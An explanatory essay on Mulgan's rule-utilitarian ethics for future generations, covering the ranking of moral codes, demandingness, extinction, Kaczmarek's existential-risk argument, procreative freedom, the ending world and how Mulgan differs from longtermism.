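Mulgan ranks moral outlooks, which may include virtues as well as rules. According to Sauchelli, he considers what would happen across the possible futures if we tried to teach each outlook, then ranks them by total expected well-being after subtracting the burden of teaching them. An act is right if someone who had internalised the best outlook would perform it. Mulgan sets aside the burden of changing people's existing moral beliefs, which would otherwise make some outlooks too demanding.

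Here is an invented example. Code A suits affluence, and yields 100 units of well-being if the future is affluent but only 10 if it is broken. Code B prepares people for scarcity. It yields 90 and 50, and costs 3 units more to teach. If p is the probability of a broken future, then:

Value of A = 100(1 − p) + 10p = 100 − 90p

Value of B = 90(1 − p) + 50p − 3 = 87 − 40p

When p is 0.2, A scores 82 and B scores 79. When p is 0.3, A scores 73 and B scores 75. They tie at 0.26. Just above that point we should teach B, even though an affluent future is still nearly three times as likely as a broken one, because B is only a little worse than A in an affluent future and much better in a broken one.

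The example treats p as fixed, but what we teach may affect it. If teaching B would cut the probability of a broken future from 0.2 to 0.1, B would be worth 83 and would beat A after all. A flexible code might do better than either. Suppose code C teaches people to recognise what kind of world they are in and to adapt. It is 6 units more burdensome to teach than A, and yields 97 in an affluent future and 45 in a broken one. With p fixed again, C is the best of the three when p is between about 0.24 and 0.33. Mulgan values this flexibility highly. In *Utilitarianism* he describes the central task as enabling future people to think creatively about the possible worlds in *their* future, because we don't know which moral questions will matter most to them or how they will answer them.

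### Could we justify ourselves to people in a broken future?

Nobody knows the value of p, which is one attraction of Mulgan's proposal that we imagine justifying ourselves to people in a credible future. In *Answering to future people* and a companion article on justifying present partiality to possible future people, he uses the proposal to examine this partiality, which gives the interests of people alive now more weight than those of future people. In his simplified case, present people can avoid a broken future only by giving up favourable conditions, and they refuse with the excuse that this is too much to ask.

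This would be awkward to say to people who live without favourable conditions every day because of that refusal. They may hold us responsible for things we regard as excusable, and Mulgan asks whether we should then follow their judgement or our own. Neither is neutral, since we tend to exaggerate what we need and they might underrate the sacrifices of people who died long ago. But they would know much better than we do what such a life is like, so an excuse that depends on that life being unbearable should at least make sense to them.

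The test can conflict with the ranking of codes. When p is 0.2 and we can't affect it, A is the best code to teach. If the future turns out to be broken anyway, its inhabitants get 10 units when they could have had 47, after allowing for the extra burden of teaching B. They could complain about this even if they knew the odds had been good, but a utilitarian has to say that a reasonable gamble can end badly, so their complaint does not prove that teaching A was wrong. The test works better as a check on our tendency to favour ourselves than as a replacement for weighing probabilities.

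### Is the theory too demanding?

Critics have long complained that utilitarians ask too much of people. Sauchelli separates two versions of the complaint. A theory can be too demanding because it forbids people to favour those they care about, or because it requires them to do as much good as possible. He takes Mulgan's test to show how much partiality between generations a theory allows, and he suspects it is not very much. It is hard to imagine justifying conspicuous consumption to people whose poverty it helped to cause.

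Mulgan claims that the ideal outlook would still be fairly close to common sense, because there are limits to what human beings can learn. It would include honesty, generosity and an aversion to murder. That is plausible, but it doesn't answer the worry about partiality. Someone could be honest, generous and horrified by murder and still believe that her generation must give up most of its luxuries for people born two hundred years from now.

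Sauchelli also doubts that demanding outlooks are hard to teach. Novice Buddhists learn an impersonal ethics based on the belief that there is no enduring self. Other societies have taught people to accept human sacrifice, witch hunts and suicide attacks, apparently with little effort beyond starting early. He adds that most liberal societies already have the educational practices needed to make people more impartial between generations.

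These examples show that people can learn to act against their own interests, but most are poor evidence about impartiality. Suicide attackers and witch hunters typically act for their own group or their own god, and loyalty to a group may be much easier to teach than equal concern for strangers who don't exist yet. Novice Buddhists are better evidence, though people who enter a religious order aren't a random sample. In the invented example, the result depends on the extra 3 units that B costs to teach. If Sauchelli is right and the extra cost is zero, B is better once p exceeds 0.2. If teaching impartiality is much harder than he thinks and the extra cost is 13, B is better only once p exceeds 0.46.

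A deeper objection is that the difficulty of teaching a rule seems the wrong kind of reason for excusing people from following it. Sauchelli imagines someone who spends fifteen minutes counting the blades of grass in his lawn when he could be helping his local community. Most people would say he may do this. On Mulgan's theory, he apparently may because teaching people otherwise would be too difficult, which seems to have little to do with why it is permissible. Mulgan could answer that counting grass falls within the sphere of choice that rights protect. This is a better explanation, and Sauchelli grants that the theory may have other ways to explain the case. But the size of the sphere depends on what else people could do with the time, so in a broken world the man might have to dig for water instead.

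Sauchelli tries to repair the theory by appealing to human nature. He follows the philosopher Edouard Machery in defining human nature as the set of traits that humans tend to have as a result of their evolution. If a rule is hard to learn because it conflicts with these traits, as a rule telling parents to neglect their children would be, the difficulty is always relevant, since a moral theory shouldn't require what its followers can't do. Sauchelli regards this as only a partial solution. Individuals differ, and a code tailored to each person's nature would be very complicated. Some natural traits also seem to deserve no protection. The difficulty violent people have in learning to restrain themselves, for example, shouldn't count in favour of a more lenient code.

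A rule utilitarian could accept that the trouble counts but say that it rarely matters, because victims' suffering nearly always outweighs it. Anyone who thinks it shouldn't count at all needs a way to decide which traits matter, and can't get one from human nature.

Sauchelli doesn't think it would seriously damage the theory if it turned out to be demanding. When we allow ourselves to run catastrophic risks, future people bear the burden, so a lenient theory may be more demanding overall than a strict one. Dividing the burden fairly might not make it light either. Some people would ask each of us to do only what we would have to do if everyone contributed. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Andreas Mogensen's paper *Moral demands and the far future*, this proposal backfires once future generations count among the contributors. With climate change, at least, later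 generations can't do our share of the work, because they can't cut this decade's emissions.

Sauchelli's argument works against anyone who objects to heavy burdens as such. It is less effective against people who distinguish requiring a sacrifice from permitting a harm, and who think morality may not demand the sacrifice even to prevent something worse. They would say that adding up everyone's burdens already assumes utilitarian reasoning. But they would then have to explain to people in a broken future why it was acceptable to impose on them a sacrifice that was too much to ask of their ancestors.

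## What follows for human extinction and the long-term future?

People in a broken future could resent their ancestors and reject their excuses, but if humanity dies out, nobody will be there to do so. We then can't apply Mulgan's test of justifying ourselves to future people. In *Utilitarianism*, Mulgan calls such futures empty because they contain no creatures whose lives can go well or badly. He asks whether utilitarians should expect an inhabited future to be better than an empty one. We can't answer that question with a theory about how to share scarce water.

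The answer depends partly on what would be bad about extinction. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that the deaths can't be all that is bad about it, since billions of people will die even if humanity survives. Some philosophers think the main loss would be the flourishing lives that people would otherwise have lived. Others think that humanity itself is valuable and that we should conserve it. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people.

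On the total view, a broken future can be worse than extinction. Suppose each person in the first generation has a life worth 10 units, and each later generation is the same size but has lives worth 2 units less than the one before. Lives in the sixth generation are worth zero, and later lives are worse than nothing. By the eleventh generation, the total across all generations has fallen to zero, and if the decline continues, the total would have been higher had humanity died out at the start. So a utilitarian can't prefer survival to extinction without some forecast of how people will live.

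### Starships and the dominance argument

Mulgan compares how different theories treat extinction in *What Exactly Is Wrong with Human Extinction?*, a 2018 talk that appears in Schefczyk and Schmidt-Petri's *Utility, Progress, and Technology* (2021). In his example, scientists discover that cosmic rays will instantly and painlessly kill everything on Earth in two hundred years. People can either stay and make the remaining lives as pleasant as possible, or build starships on which a small population would live for generations in the hope that distant descendants will settle another planet. The starships would use so many resources that life on Earth would become much worse. Life on board would be harsh too, with strict population control and almost no freedom to decide whether to have children.

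Contractualists who follow T. M. Scanlon ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. The people left on Earth have a strong objection to the starships, while those who would flourish on the distant planet cannot object to our staying, because they would then never exist. It seems that contractualists could at most permit the starships, which would make saving humanity an optional project like any other.

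Utilitarians have the opposite problem. If humanity survives the next few centuries, it might last for billions of years and contain an astronomical amount of well-being. Any reduction in the risk of extinction then seems to outweigh any loss to people now. Mulgan calls this the dominance argument and finds its conclusion as hard to accept as the contractualists'.

He also thinks it would be a mistake to give humanity's survival a special value of its own. Suppose a hundred million people can enjoy good lives for one century, after which humanity dies out. Alternatively, humanity can last a thousand centuries in space, with a hundred people leaving cold storage each century to live less good lives. The longer history contains 100,000 people instead of 100 million, and every one of them would have been better off in the shorter history. Mulgan finds it very plausible that the shorter history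 is better. This example is an objection to giving humanity's survival overriding weight, but someone who gave it only a little weight could agree with him about this case.

### Hooker's limit on sacrifice

Rule utilitarians might hope to escape the dominance argument because they count the burden of teaching a demanding code. Hooker's code requires people to break its usual rules when doing so would prevent a disaster. Sauchelli explains that Hooker thinks an unlimited version of this requirement would be extremely burdensome to instil. The code therefore requires people to help those in greater need even at significant personal sacrifice, but that sacrifice "is to be assessed aggregatively, not iteratively".

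Assessing costs iteratively means looking only at the next sacrifice. Twenty dollars is always a small price for helping someone in desperate need, so a person who gets such a request every week would have to give every time, for a total of $52,000 over fifty years. If she assesses the cost aggregatively, she may count everything she has already given, so at some point she has done enough.

In *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up*, Patrick Kaczmarek (2016) argues that the burden of teaching the rule does not limit its demands on existential risk. Existential risks threaten humanity with extinction or the permanent loss of most of its potential. He supposes that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. Reducing the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would then add 100 billion lives in expectation. Even if a rule strict enough to achieve this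 were so burdensome that it halved the value of life for ten billion people in each of ten generations, the loss would be equivalent to 50 billion lives, half the gain.

These numbers depend on counting it as a loss when happy people who could have existed never do. Kaczmarek suggests that anyone who sees no reason to create happy people can restate his case with a broken world as the catastrophe instead of extinction, since people would live through a broken world.

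One reply Mulgan lists is that every generation would have to bear the burden of a demanding code. This matters because, if all 10¹⁶ people had to live under the rule, it would cancel the gain by taking just a thousandth of one per cent of the value of each life, or about seven hours out of eighty years. But the burden need not last longer than the danger. Mogensen reports the philosopher Toby Ord's view that humanity now faces an unsustainable level of risk, which is unlikely to last more than a few centuries. A code could demand heavy sacrifices for that period and much less afterwards, in which case Kaczmarek's argument would still hold.

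A better reply for Mulgan is to question the figure of 10¹⁶ future lives. Humanity may be almost certain to die out long before that many people have lived, even if it avoids extinction soon. If the chance of such a long future is one in a million, the gain falls from 100 billion lives to 100,000, and the burdensome rule is no longer worth teaching. Nobody has good evidence for that probability or for a much higher one.

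Kaczmarek doesn't think his argument refutes rule consequentialism. He claims that removing persistent global harms such as hunger would significantly improve humanity's long-run chances, so people could expect their lives to get better under a general rule about minimising existential risk. He contrasts this indirect approach with a direct one, such as sending inspectors to Iran's nuclear facilities, which reduces only the nuclear threat. Feeding and clothing the poorest Iranians helps them and arguably also stabilises the region. Individuals would need to learn only the general rule, and institutions could do the complicated calculations.

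The philosopher Hilary Greaves suggested to Kaczmarek that faster development might also bring dangerous technologies sooner. He answers that the danger depends on how humanity makes the transition, not on how long it takes, just as running through a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the risk. He thinks a world without hunger would be better prepared, but concedes that we are "problematically clueless" about how particular interventions will affect the far future.

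Kaczmarek's answer relies on the kind of convergence between present and future interests that Mulgan thinks we can no longer take for granted. It would be very fortunate if feeding the hungry were also the best protection against extinction. If better laboratory security did more good per dollar, the rule would put that ahead of feeding the hungry. Even if Kaczmarek is right about hunger, the rule could make humanity as a whole better off while still demanding a great deal from the affluent people who pay for it.

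### The freedom not to have children

Humanity could also die out because people stop having children. Mulgan (2009) explains in *Rule Consequentialism and Non-identity* that act utilitarians allow people almost no freedom in deciding whether to have a child. People must have one if that would add the most happiness, and must not if their money would do more good elsewhere. Most people think there is no obligation either way.

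Hooker defends the common view with the example of a nephew who refuses to have children. If everyone refused, humanity would die out. But Hooker thinks we should ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to refuse. Plenty of people would still have children because they want them, so he sees no need for an obligation.

Mulgan also argues, following John Stuart Mill, that given what human beings are like, things generally go better if people make major decisions for themselves, and few decisions are bigger than whether to have a child. His condition is that we can be reasonably confident this freedom won't lead to underpopulation or overpopulation. He accepts that there could be creatures whose well-being would be greatest under coercion, and that the appropriate code for them would allow it and might require it.

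Mosquera (2022), in *Rule-consequentialism, procreative freedom, and future generations*, argues that both very low and excessive birth rates are a problem for rule-consequentialism. Suppose women have 1.4 children each on average, when 2.1 would keep the population stable. Each generation is then two-thirds the size of the last, so eight billion people become about 140 million after ten generations and a dozen after fifty. If women instead have 2.3 children each, there are more than 750 billion people after fifty generations. Campbell, Kolk and Mosquera (2022), in *Universal procreation rights and future generations*, argue that a universal right to have children must have limits because childbearing above the replacement level is eventually unsustainable. One limit is a "compossibility constraint", which requires that people can all exercise their rights together.

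Birth rates don't have to stay the same for fifty generations. A shrinking society could offer parents money and childcare while leaving everyone free not to have children. Mulgan's version of rule utilitarianism has an advantage here, because each generation can change what it teaches the next. But Mosquera's challenge is to avoid both extremes while remaining liberal, and the incentives might fail. A rule utilitarian would then have to consider an obligation to have children, however unwelcome.

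In a broken world, the more immediate danger is having too many children. If a tank holds enough water for five of ten people, the birth of an eleventh cuts the other ten's chance of survival from 50 per cent to about 45. The ideal code would therefore probably restrict having children.

### A world that will end anyway

In *From Brad to worse*, Mulgan introduced the ending world, where humanity faces extinction in about two hundred years and can do nothing to avoid it. Unlike in the cosmic ray case, there are no starships, so the dominance argument doesn't apply because no sacrifice could secure a far future. People can still affect how many others live before the end and how well they live.

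Mulgan argues that the ending world challenges the commitment to procreative liberty, and Hooker's example suggests one reason. The nephew could refuse to have children because other people's children would keep the species going. In the ending world nobody's children can do that, so a defender of liberty has to show that free choices would make the last two centuries go well, which they might not. If most people despair and have no children, the last survivors will grow old with nobody to grow their food or nurse them. If people keep having children as usual, those born in the final decade will die before they are ten. A code that avoided both outcomes might have to encourage births for most of the period and discourage them near the end. Such a code may be compatible with liberty, but Hooker's argument doesn't show that it is.

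Mulgan's book *Philosophy for an ending world* (2024) consists of imaginary lectures and debates among philosophers who live in this world. They discuss pessimism, the existence of God, whether it is permissible to create new people and whether to escape into virtual reality. In his abstract for the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2024), Mulgan describes the ending world as both a credible possible future and an interesting thought experiment. A central question of the book is whether we could equip our descendants to flourish there even if we can't imagine doing so ourselves. Mulgan thinks this requires projects spanning generations to reshape inherited customs and values until they make sense even for those who will see humanity end.

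Many things that people now value depend on future people to continue them. A scientist may spend her career on a treatment that will take another century to perfect, and a couple may plant oaks that only their great-grandchildren will see fully grown. The ending world has eight generations left, at twenty-five years each. People in the first generation could hardly stop caring about such projects, but they could teach their children to care more about music or friendship, which don't need a distant future. Those children could then shift their own children's values further in the same direction.

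Sauchelli explains that Mulgan distinguishes imagination, the ability to picture things, from imaginativeness, the ability to recognise or invent new possibilities. A morally imaginative person invents new ethical possibilities, and a morally creative person puts them into practice. Mulgan regards both abilities as collective. Innovators start from moral concepts that other people developed. They also need others to debate their ideas and institutions to support them, so one brilliant reformer in the first generation would not be enough.

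Teaching people to want what they can have is harmless when nobody can give them more. It is more worrying when the present generation could still prevent the broken future, because teaching descendants to be content with little may be easier than leaving them enough. Mulgan's test of justifying ourselves to future people gives limited protection here, because those people would complain less if the teaching succeeded.

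### How this differs from longtermism

Longtermists believe that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Like Mulgan, they count future people equally. In *Utilitarianism*, Mulgan argues that the future should dominate our ethical thinking, but in his 2018 talk he rejects the stronger claim that threats of extinction should always dominate it. He discusses the argument for that claim without mentioning longtermism by name, so his further contrasts with it have to be inferred.

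Longtermists often ask where one more dollar or career would do the most good, while Mulgan, following Parfit, asks what people do together. Parfit warned that people who look only at their own acts tend to ignore small chances and imperceptible effects, which can add up to enormous harm. That warning partly supports longtermists, who take tiny reductions in risk seriously. But the collective approach can change the verdict on particular projects. Mulgan asks whether a willingness to abandon a ruined Earth would have bad effects in other, more plausible futures, and whether the fantasy of escape stops the very rich from seeing that they need to change. Someone who assessed the starships only as a way of avoiding extinction would leave out these possible harms.

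Mulgan is also more pessimistic than Ord. In a passage that Mogensen quotes, Ord sees "something extraordinarily vast and valuable" beyond the present dangers. Mulgan concentrates on futures that are both credible and worrying, and he finds problems even in futures that look good. Digital minds might replace human beings, but if they felt nothing, a galaxy full of them would have no one in it. Even if machines could make any object out of air, people would still have conflicts, because not everyone who wants to be pre-eminent can be. Ord would not necessarily disagree, because he is describing humanity's potential, not predicting that people will fulfil it. They differ mainly over which futures most need attention.

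Mulgan's focus on teaching is harder to reconcile with longtermists' concern about near-term extinction. Mulgan and the longtermists can agree that good values are worth passing on, but teaching them takes generations, and some dangers could arrive sooner. According to Mogensen, Ord attributes a fifth of this century's total risk to engineered pandemics. If one killed everybody in 2060, there would be no next generation to teach. Mulgan could answer that the best outlook also guides people now, and that anyone who had internalised it would pay for defences against pandemics.

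It is hard to say how much present people should give up for future people. Mulgan suggests combining contractualist obligations to particular people with utilitarian obligations to promote future well-being. This would give present people a claim that doesn't depend on total well-being. But if slightly reducing the risk of extinction is worth 100 billion lives, that claim will make no practical difference unless the theory also limits the weight given to such large numbers. Mulgan proposes no limit in the talk and says only that the combined view is worth pursuing.
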